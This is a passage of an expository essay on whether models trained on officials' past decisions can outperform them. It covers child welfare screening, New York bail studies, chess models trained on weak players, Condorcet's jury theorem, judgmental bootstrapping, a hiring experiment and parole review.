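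Screening changed most among the reports with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6 points from about 9. This is probably because the default to investigate applies to every family with a high enough score, which leaves screeners less room to treat similar families differently. The reduction lasted among these reports, but across all reports the gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then grew again.

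A default of this kind does not change racial differences in the scores themselves. Research reported by the Pulitzer Center found that if the tool alone had determined which reports to investigate, at a similar overall rate, two-thirds of the Black children reported would have been investigated, compared with about half of the others. The tool may therefore have narrowed the gap partly because screeners did not always follow it.

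Two evaluations from Stanford University reached more cautious conclusions. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) studied the original version. According to Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), they found that accuracy improved but the gain partly faded, and that there were no large or consistent differences between racial groups. Their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), compared about 20,000 children reported after an update to the tool with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. Racial differences had generally narrowed but not disappeared. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, or tell what would have happened without the COVID-19 pandemic.

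Using removals to judge whether the tool improved decisions raises a further problem. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a screener's decision as a miss if the county did not investigate and a child went into foster care within six months. By this measure, misses fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. In a footnote, they acknowledge that removals may reflect error and bias, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often that happens. This supports comparing decisions before and after the tool, but does not show that removal measures maltreatment equally well for both groups. If removal is a less accurate measure for one group, the tool and its evaluation share the same error.

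An experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, avoided much of this problem by using hospital records. Grimon and Mills randomly gave child protection workers access to a similar tool's scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. According to the Allegheny department's review, access also reduced the gap between Black and white children in such injuries by 56 per cent. But only 4 per cent of the children in Larimer's system were Black, so that figure is based on few cases.

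Allegheny's investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence whether they seek a child's removal. But it influences which families they investigate, and therefore which removals can enter later training data. The tool is still in use, according to the county's web page. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have adopted similar tools, while Oregon stopped using its algorithm after critics warned that it could disproportionately affect Black families.

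## Bail in New York City: a model of the judges that did better than the judges

Bail allows a clearer test than child protection, because a released defendant either comes to court or does not. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared New York City's bail judges with an outcome model, which predicted missed court dates, and a decision model, which predicted the judges' own choices. Both models did better than the judges, even though the decision model was trained without any data on what defendants did after their release.

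New York is one of a few states that tell bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will not return to court. A judge can release the defendant outright, set an amount of bail or refuse release. The study classifies each defendant as either released or jailed, and a defendant who could not pay bail counts as jailed.

The records cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a release decision. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside about 203,000 of these for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges had released 73.6 per cent of the defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers gave the outcome model each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any earlier missed court dates. They left out race and ethnicity and had no data on how defendants behaved or dressed in court.

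Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the outcome model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have seen it and thought jail too harsh a response.

### Starting from the most lenient judges

To find out which it was, the researchers compared the judges. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 per cent of defendants, the second group 6.6 percentage points fewer, and the strictest group 22.3 points fewer.

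Suppose each group hears 1,000 cases. The most lenient judges release 829 defendants and the second group releases 763. To compare a model with the second group, the researchers had the model choose 66 of the 829 to jail, which also leaves 763 free. This avoids the problem of selective labels because the lenient judges had released all 829, so court records show which of them missed court.

The second most lenient group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient group, and so had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. With the same number of extra detentions, the outcome model would have cut missed court dates by 20.1 per cent. It could have matched the judges' 9.9 per cent cut by jailing only 2.8 points more. If the judges had jailed people in the model's order of risk, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of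 defendants, but only a third did. The judges were therefore ranking defendants badly, which a high tolerance for risk cannot explain.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a court in which the outcome model made every decision. The model would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail by about 42 per cent with the same number of missed court dates. These main results assume that defendants whom the judges jailed would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. If instead everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the reductions shrink to 14 and 19 per cent respectively.

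### The decision model's results

The researchers then ran the same comparison with the decision model. They took the people the lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those the model rated most likely to be jailed by a judge. This matched the second group's 9.9 per cent cut in missed court dates by raising the detention rate 4.7 percentage points instead of 6.6. Raising it 6.6 points cut them by 13.4 per cent.

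| Group of judges | Extra detention (points) | Cut if chosen at random | Cut by the judges | Cut by the decision model | Cut by the outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 | about 8% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 | about 12% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 | about 16% | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest | 22.3 | about 27% | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

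Jailing 66 of 829 people at random means jailing about 8 per cent of them, which would prevent about 8 per cent of missed court dates. The second group's judges beat this by about two percentage points, the decision model by more than five and the outcome model by 12.

Kleinberg and colleagues say that the decision model achieved roughly half of the outcome model's improvement over the judges. That is about right when measured by how many extra people each would need to jail. When measured by missed court dates, the share was between a third and a half.

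The decision model could have done better only because it averaged out noise between judges. To rule this out, the researchers trained separate models on individual judges who each had at least 5,000 cases. Every one of these models also did better than the stricter groups of judges. Because the comparison was with groups, it does not show that each model did better than the particular judge it was trained on.

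Outside New York, a decision model also did better than the judges in federal data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties. Those data do not identify individual judges, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison that starts from the most lenient ones.

### Whether judges misread what they saw

The decision model did better than the judges even though it never saw the defendants, so when the judges departed from it, they must have done more harm than good on average. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges were treating noise, such as a defendant's demeanour, as if it were informative.

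This doesn't mean that demeanour carries no information, as a little algebra shows. Let m be the risk that judges see, on average, in defendants with a given file. A particular judge sees a risk of m + w in a particular defendant, where w comes from everything outside the file. The defendant's true risk is m + v. The judge's squared error is then (v − w)², while the squared error of a model that outputs m is v². The judge's average error is smaller than the model's only if

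E[vw] > ½ E[w²].

When a judge thinks a defendant is 10 points riskier than the file suggests, the judge beats the model only if such defendants are, on average, more than five points riskier. If the true difference is three points, the judge has noticed something real but overreacted, and would do better to ignore it. (The New York comparison ranks defendants instead of measuring squared errors, but the trade-off is similar.) The term w also includes the effects of the judge's tiredness or mood, so we can't tell from the decision model's success how much of the harm came from misread cues and how much from causes unrelated to the defendant.

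*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that some judges in another city, a large one in the mid-Atlantic region, do use such cues well. Judges there see a risk score before deciding bail. The study compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, counting both missed court dates and new arrests. About 10 per cent of the judges did better than the score. These judges also did better than a model trained to predict their own release decisions, so something outside the file must have helped them. The other judges did worse than the model of their decisions.

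The two kinds of judge overrode the score about equally often and for defendants with similar files, but they reacted differently to irrelevant events. Soon after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges became much more likely to jail unrelated defendants whose files showed low risk, although defendants had not become more dangerous. The skilled judges largely ignored such events. Replacing every judge with a model of past decisions would remove these overreactions, but it would also lose what the skilled judges had noticed.

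### Judges may have had other aims

A judge who jails someone for seeming violent will look mistaken if researchers count only missed court dates. New York law tells judges to disregard the risk of violence, but they may consider it anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked whether the outcome model would have done worse than the judges on other measures. At the same release rate, it would have reduced re-arrests by 11 per cent and arrests for violent crime by 15 per cent, although they trained it only on missed court dates. They report this check for the outcome model, not the decision model, so it only indirectly supports the claim about misread cues. They also had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which some judges may have wanted to protect.

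Ashesh Rambachan, one of the two economists who analysed police searches, developed a test for this problem and applied it to the New York records. He found that at least 32 per cent of judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Expected utility maximisation means choosing the action with the best expected result, given one's aims and knowledge. He also estimated that at least 20 per cent made systematic mistakes in predicting risk from defendants' characteristics.

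The second figure is a share of judges and does not measure the size of their mistakes, so Courthouse News is wrong to infer from it that algorithms would be 20 per cent more accurate than judges. Both figures are also minimums, because a judge who predicts badly may still pass the test if some unusual set of aims could explain the same decisions. This may be why the test identifies far fewer judges as poor predictors than the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the outcome model did better than each of the 25 busiest judges.

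Rambachan's result makes it harder to explain all the judges' apparent errors by what the judges were trying to achieve. But it does not settle whether a court should use a model. He writes that the effect of replacing judges with an algorithm depends on what policymakers want to achieve.

### How far the unknown outcomes matter

The comparison that starts from the most lenient judges doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but it does assume that those judges weren't unusually good at spotting unreliable defendants from cues outside the file. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their files suggest. The model would then start with a better group than the stricter judges had, and some of its apparent success would be due to the lenient judges' skill.

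Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training an outcome model only on people whom the lenient judges had released. If those judges had a special skill, the model's predictions would be too low for people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right. A second test used the fact that the same judge releases more people in some places and periods than in others. It also found no sign that judges made good use of unrecorded information.

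The comparison still leaves out the 17 per cent of defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed. A decision model that ran a whole court would have to decide their cases too. When the researchers simulated this, the decision model again ranked between the judges and the outcome model, but the result depends on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

### What else the decision model learned

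The decision model probably did worse than the outcome model because it learned judges' shared habits, including ones that don't help predict missed court dates. One likely habit is jailing people because the charge is serious. Judges jailed about 41 per cent of defendants charged with a violent felony, compared with 26 per cent of all defendants. But when Kleinberg and colleagues summarised their outcome model with a linear regression, a violent felony charge slightly lowered the predicted risk of missing court, other things being equal. The judges may have thought these defendants were likely to flee, or they may have worried about public safety. In either case, a decision model learns to jail these defendants.

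Ludwig and Mullainathan found in a study of mug shots that judges also react to defendants' faces. They asked people to compare images and work out what their algorithm was responding to. Judges were less likely to jail people who looked well groomed or had fuller faces. Race and other demographic facts did not explain these effects.

The New York decision model was not given photographs of defendants, so it could not learn to favour the well-groomed ones. Any influence of grooming on the judges became part of w in the algebra above, and the model averaged over it. Mug shots would have made the model better at predicting the judges' decisions, but its own decisions would probably have been worse, unless grooming helps to predict who returns to court. An agency that adds data to make a decision model better at predicting its officials' decisions can therefore lose part of the benefit that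 Kleinberg and colleagues found.

### Racial disparity

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) set out to measure how differently New York's judges treat white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They count missing court or being arrested for a new crime as misbehaviour.

Because of selective labels, Arnold and colleagues first had to estimate the average risk in each group. If a judge released everyone, they could measure it directly from how all the defendants behaved. No judge does, but some come fairly close, so the researchers looked at how misconduct changes as judges release more people and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. They did this separately for white and Black defendants, then used the results to correct each judge's release rates for differences in risk.

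Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points, or 62 per cent of the overall gap. On the most conservative estimate, 87 per cent of judges discriminated against Black defendants, and stricter judges discriminated more. Arnold and colleagues found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges treat individuals according to accurate beliefs about their group.

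A decision model trained on these judges could inherit their discrimination, though perhaps only part of it if race is not in the data. When Arnold and colleagues controlled for recorded facts such as criminal history and type of crime, the 4.2-point gap shrank by only 17 per cent, so most of the discrimination was between defendants whose files looked similar. A model with no information about their race would give them similar scores. But long arrest records could act as a proxy for race, as in Mayson's New Orleans example, and the model would then also penalise Black defendants for their records.

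None of these studies measured the decision model's own racial disparity, though Kleinberg and colleagues had the data to do so. They report that Black defendants made up 57.3 per cent of those jailed by the judges and 59.8 per cent of those jailed by the outcome model, compared with 48.8 per cent of all defendants. The Hispanic share of those jailed was slightly lower under the outcome model, at 30.2 per cent compared with 31.6 per cent under the judges.

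The researchers also limited the outcome model so that following it would jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had. It would still have cut missed court dates by 24.6 per cent, almost as much as without the limit. With equal release rates required for all races, the cut was still 23.0 per cent. A court could impose the same limits on a decision model, but nobody has reported how much they would worsen its results.

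### What judges do with an algorithm's advice

The gains in New York depend on judges following the model. In practice, risk scores have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and judges often override them. When New York's judges made the decisions in the study, they already had a recommendation from a local non-profit, based on six items such as whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. They seem to have given it only modest weight. The recommendation was also a weak predictor of who would miss court. In felony cases, 7 per cent of defendants recommended for release missed court, compared with 16 per cent of those not recommended.

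Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which researchers gave eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, guidelines based on predicted risk. These judges' decisions matched the recommendations much more often than the other judges' would have by chance. They released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges had not been making the best decisions by their own standards, since otherwise they would have had no reason to change. That is plausible, but judges may also follow official guidelines because decisions that agree with them are easier to defend.

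In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped sharply at the score where the algorithm's advice changed from release to detention, so the advice influenced judges there too. But judges often overrode it. Angelova and colleagues estimate that, on average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, compared with following the score at the same release rates. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. The less skilled judges also widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, while the skilled ones generally narrowed it.

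These results suggest that a court could gain by restricting overrides for most judges and leaving the skilled ones free to depart from the score. The skilled judges would be hard to pick out in advance. They were spread evenly from lenient to strict, and resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. To identify them, a court would have to track what happened to the people each judge released and compare the results with the algorithm's.

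## A chess model that outplayed the people it copied

A model of New York's bail judges did better than the judges because it averaged out their inconsistency. Chess allows a cleaner test of how far a model can surpass the people it imitates, because every game has a result and regular players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on weak players' games and found that some of the models played better than any of those players.

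The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. The researchers trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points available in their games.) Each model takes a game as a string of characters and predicts what comes next, without being given the board or the rules. The transcripts include the result but not the players' ratings. These are decision models, because the label is the move that a person made.

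A model of this kind assigns a probability to each possible next move, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At temperature 1 it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it plays a move with a probability of 10 per cent one time in ten. Near temperature zero it almost always plays the most probable move.

Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels of difficulty. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 near temperature zero. At higher temperatures, they did not outperform the players they had copied. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them at any temperature.

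Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimates, playing the most probable move raised the 1000 model's chance of winning from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the sound move is still the most common one.

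### Why the most common move can beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature has to be low for this to work. Suppose k experts are equally likely to handle any given position x, and expert i makes move y with probability fᵢ(y | x). A model that fits their games perfectly learns the average,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

Let R be the average quality of a player's moves. If the model draws its moves at random from f̄, it is in effect picking an expert at random each time and copying that expert's move. Its quality is therefore the average of theirs:

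R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so this model never beats the best expert.

A model that always takes the most common move can play better than the people it copied. In an invented example, two players each find the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise, one loses a rook and the other loses the queen. Averaging their choices gives the best move 40 per cent and each blunder 30 per cent. A model that samples from this average finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, just like the players, while one that takes the most common move finds it every time.

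A model can outplay the person it copies even when it learns from only one expert. If a player makes the best move most of the time and otherwise moves at random, the player's most common move is always the best one. This fits the New York result that models of individual judges also did well.

This works only if the most common choice is a good one, which may be why the 1500 model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player isn't just a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They support this by showing that players' moves in the same position vary less as the rating ceiling rises. The evidence is limited to three datasets and to positions that occur often, mainly in openings and endgames. They also caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

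### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

Taking the most common choice amounts to holding a vote among the experts. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when such votes can be trusted. Suppose an odd number of officials, n, decide a yes-or-no case by majority, and each of them errs with probability e, independently of the others. The majority errs with probability

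E(n) = Σ C(n, k) eᵏ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k officials out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that as n grows, E(n) falls towards zero if e is below one half and rises towards 1 if e is above it.

| Officials voting | Majority's error if each errs 30% of the time | Majority's error if each errs 60% of the time |
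|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 75.3% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | about 98% |

If the agency always adopts the more common decision, a decision model trained on a large archive behaves like a very large panel. The right-hand column could describe a group where officials refuse qualified members 60 per cent of the time. Adding officials or past files makes the result worse for those members.

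Good overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose everyone who applies for a benefit is entitled to it, and officials wrongly refuse 30 per cent of the majority group and 60 per cent of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants. The officials err in 33 per cent of cases. A model that can tell the groups apart and picks the more common decision for each approves the whole majority and refuses the whole minority. It errs in only 10 per cent of cases, so it looks much better than the officials, but nobody in the minority gets the benefit.

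As in the automated benefits office, even a small gap between two groups' approval rates becomes total if one rate is above 50 per cent and the other is below it, so rates of 55 and 45 per cent become 100 and 0. The agency could keep the original rates by sampling decisions from the model's probabilities, as a chess model does with moves at temperature 1. But each applicant's result would then depend partly on chance, and the model would be no more accurate than the average official.

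The theorem also assumes that officials err independently. Suppose a fifth of files contain something that misleads every official, and that officials err independently on 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each official still errs on 30 per cent of files, but a majority of eleven now errs on about 20 per cent instead of 7.8 per cent. Officials who had the same training or follow the same faulty guidance are likely to share errors.

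### Removing noise, selecting specialists and combining knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting as one of three ways a model can outperform its sources. The researchers tested each way in a world of fictional people and places. They trained language models on short texts about this world, written by simulated experts who believed some true facts and some false ones.

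Removing noise works if the experts' errors are independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. The questions had many possible answers and the experts' errors were spread across them, so the right answer only had to be more common than any particular wrong one. Condorcet's result, by which a panel whose members err 80 per cent of the time would usually be wrong, applies to choices between two options. When officials can only approve or refuse, all the errors on a file fall on the same answer. Success at chess or trivia may therefore make removing noise look easier than it would be in a benefits office.

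Selecting specialists can work even when non-specialists share a misconception. The condition is that experts mostly handle what they know. For two experts, a and b, let r be the quality of each one's answers on a given type of case, and g the share of those cases that each one handles. The model can beat both experts only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

which means that whoever is better at a type of case also tends to handle more of it. In the simulations, experts who knew just 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, but wrote mainly about those, produced a nearly perfect model once there were enough of them. An asylum office that sends torture claims to trained specialists could meet this condition. One that assigns files at random could not.

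Combining knowledge means answering questions that no single expert could. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model has to say where the company's founder was born. This requires experts whose knowledge fits together and training texts with many examples of such combinations. Combining knowledge proved the hardest of the three. The model got 34 per cent of these questions right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60 per cent right.

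None of these methods helps if every official applies the same stricter standard to a group. In that case, there is no disagreement to average out, no specialist who treats the group properly, and no partial knowledge to combine.

### Models of clinicians and admissions committees

More than fifty years ago, psychologists found that simple statistical models could beat the people they copied. In a method called judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits such a model to an expert's judgements and then uses it in place of the expert.

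Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, which were either psychosis or neurosis. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The gain was small, but 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent were still more accurate.

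An equation from earlier research shows what a linear model gains and loses. The accuracy of the judge and of the model, each measured as a correlation with the true outcome, are

judge = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

model = G·Rₑ.

Here Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the recorded facts can predict the outcome, and Rₛ is how well such a sum can predict the judge. G measures how closely those two sums agree. C measures valid skill that a weighted sum misses, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. Using the model removes the judge's inconsistency, which held accuracy down by a factor of Rₛ, but loses the skill in C. In Goldberg's data, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.045, for a net improvement of roughly 0.03.

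Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model. A model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise and left little for a model to improve.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) brought together five such studies and added two kinds of model for comparison. He and a colleague gave one kind random weights, ensuring only that each fact counted in the right direction, and gave the other equal weights for every fact. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

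| What people were predicting | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

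The models of the judges beat the judges every time, by 0.03 to 0.17. But models with random weights did about as well, and models with equal weights did better. The judges helped by knowing which facts mattered and in which direction, but their views on how much each fact mattered added little. An agency whose officials know this much might do as well with a short points system, which applicants could read and challenge.

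Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study of 43 loan officers who predicted which firms would go bankrupt, the officers were right 74 per cent of the time and models of them 72 per cent. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios that the models used, 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better than the officers or the models, at 80 per cent.

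Larger reviews suggest that the judges in these studies were not unusually poor. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results on 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found that people on average judged fairly well. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) concluded from a meta-analysis that models of judges were more accurate than both novices and experts.

Researchers recognised the method's weakness early on. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about how much a piece of information matters, a model of their decisions will reproduce it.

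### How inconsistent screeners can expose their own bias

Noise in past decisions can also help a model correct a bias, but only if the training label includes some information about outcomes. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, explains this with a recruiter choosing between two types of candidate. The type the recruiter favours passes the interview with probability p₀, while the other type is better and passes with a higher probability, p₁. The recruiter picks the better type only when some random influence, such as mood, outweighs the bias, which happens in a share q of cases, less than half.

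The developers label a candidate 1 if the recruiter chose them and they passed, and 0 otherwise. This is the same kind of label as in the searched-and-found model of police stops. The better type scores q·p₁ and the favoured type scores (1 − q)·p₀. If the firm then always picks the type with the higher score, it picks the better one when

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

If the pass rates are 60 and 20 per cent, for example, the recruiter has to pick the better type more than 25 per cent of the time for the model to choose it. At 30 per cent, the better type scores 0.18 and the favoured type 0.14, so the model always chooses the better type and the pass rate rises from 32 to 60 per cent. At 20 per cent, the scores are 0.12 and 0.16, so the model always chooses the favoured type and the pass rate falls from 28 to 20 per cent. A decision model, with the recruiter's choice as its label, would choose the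 favoured type in both cases.

The theory assumes that whatever recruiters respond to outside the file is unrelated to the candidate's ability, and that interviewers grade fairly. Cowgill shows that if interviewers mark down the better type heavily enough, no amount of noise in the recruiters' choices will correct the bias. With the pass rates above, this happens if interviewers fail more than two-thirds of the better candidates who should have passed.

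Cowgill then ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand old applications, using the words in each résumé to predict whether the applicant had received an offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. A random half of these 800 got an interview automatically, and the rest went through the usual human screening. Interviewers did not know about the experiment.

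Human screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800. The automatic interviews added roughly another 30 per cent, whom the algorithm had approved but the screeners would have rejected. Of these, 37 per cent passed. Cowgill reports that they were 14 per cent more likely to pass than candidates whom both the screeners and the algorithm chose, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer. Those who joined the company also wrote more code. The algorithm's picks included more women, members of racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges.

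This is good evidence that an algorithm trained on a biased hiring record can find strong candidates whom screeners miss. It is weaker evidence for the theory about noise. Cowgill says the largest gains came from candidates whom screeners had treated inconsistently, but the section on the role of noise is empty in the 2020 draft. The experiment also didn't test the algorithm's rejections, because applicants with low scores still went to human screeners.

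Using such an algorithm can remove the noise in human decisions that made it work. When screeners learned that the algorithm had approved a candidate, they agreed in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent when they judged independently. If screeners defer to the algorithm, the next version will have fewer unusual choices to learn from.

### What counts as better in a public decision

In their proofs, Zhang and colleagues take the measure of quality as given and assume it is the same for every expert. That is reasonable in chess, where everyone is trying to win, but officials may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Suppose 60 per cent of judges think a certain first offence deserves jail and 40 per cent disagree. A model that picks the more common decision will jail every such offender. This makes sentencing consistent, but there may have been no errors to remove, and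 the view of 40 per cent of the judges no longer affects any of these cases. A legislature should decide whether that is an improvement.

Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in which two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated disagreements about aims from disagreements about facts. In 1974 the city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what they wanted from a bullet and asked ballistics experts to rate the available ones on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each factor mattered, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the one in use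 and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. A model trained on the city's earlier choices of ammunition would have mixed the council's aims with its often mistaken beliefs about ballistics.

Even when officials agree on the aim, an agency may not know whether the majority is right. It can measure noise by giving several officials the same files, which Cowgill recommends doing before building a model. But if 60 per cent of them refuse an application and 40 per cent approve it, the split doesn't show which side is mistaken. Zhang and colleagues could measure how good their models were by having them play 300 games. A benefits office would need people to reexamine a sample of files with more time and information than the caseworkers had, and those reviewers might share the caseworkers' errors.

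## Parole boards: a model of past decisions as a check, and as a brake on change

Few agencies have the staff to re-examine every decision, but they can use a model of past decisions to choose which to review. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose this for courts, parole boards, asylum offices and other bodies that decide individual cases. Officials would go on deciding as before. The model would flag decisions that most other officials would probably not have made, and a reviewer would look at those first.

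Appeal systems already correct mistakes by passing some cases to larger panels with more time. Laqueur and Copus argue that these systems choose the cases badly. Filing fees deter both people with weak claims and people who can't pay, and preliminary screening by court staff is expensive and produces its own errors. Better screening would help even if the reviewers were no wiser than the original officials, because a court that reviewed only mistakes would correct half of them by tossing a coin.

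### Synthetic crowdsourcing

The agency trains a model on all its past decisions, using any recorded fact that helps to predict them except those unrelated to the merits, such as which official heard the case, the time of day, the results of the cases just before it, and whether the official's football team won the night before. The model's prediction averages over these excluded facts. Laqueur and Copus call the method synthetic crowdsourcing because the prediction approximates a vote in which every official decides the case many times, in good moods and bad. They cite Condorcet's theorem as a reason to trust this imagined vote. The method is a form of judgmental bootstrapping that uses machine learning instead of a linear formula.

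The agency then compares each actual decision, D, with the predicted chance of a favourable one, p. The difference, |D − p|, is the decision's "degree of error". Suppose the model gives an asylum claim a 0.95 chance of success. If the officer grants it, the degree of error is 0.05 and the case needs no review, but if the officer refuses it, the degree of error is 0.95 and the case goes to the top of the list for review. Where officials split evenly, either decision scores 0.5, which more likely means that the law is unclear than that an official has made a mistake.

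A court could review every decision that scores above 0.5. If its rules require reviewers to defer to the original official unless the mistake is clear, it could review only those above 0.8. It could also charge lower fees to appeal against decisions with higher scores.

This use of a decision model avoids several problems of outcome models. Every case has a decision, so there are no selective labels, and the method works for questions that can't be checked against a later event, such as whether a workplace was hostile. Nobody wins or loses a case because of a score, so the court can publish the model. An applicant who games it gains only a review, which a weak case will probably fail. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus 2020) applies the same idea to the US Courts of Appeals, which have too many cases to give each one full attention.

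### Parole hearings in California

*Machines Finding Injustice* sets out the method without testing it on real decisions. Copus's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, applies it to California parole hearings. Laqueur and Venancio's *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* uses text-processing software to study the transcripts of all hearings from 2011 to 2014, more than 8,000 in total. A separate team has collected 35,105 transcripts from 2007 to 2019 to build a similar review tool, described in *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021).

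California's parole board has good reason to want its refusals checked. Under state law, the board should normally release people who have served enough time to be eligible, and may refuse only if someone poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. In 2019 it scheduled 6,061 hearings and granted parole in 1,184. One commissioner runs each hearing with a deputy's help. The governor's staff review every grant but only a small fraction of refusals, and a court will overturn a refusal only if there is "no modicum" of evidence that the person is dangerous. Someone refused parole may wait three to 15 years for another hearing. Most hearing transcripts are 100 to 150 pages long, so nobody can easily check whether similar people got similar results.

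Luck affects the outcome of these hearings. In a doctoral thesis on them, Hong found that commissioners vary widely in how punitive they are, and that which one is assigned significantly influences the decision.

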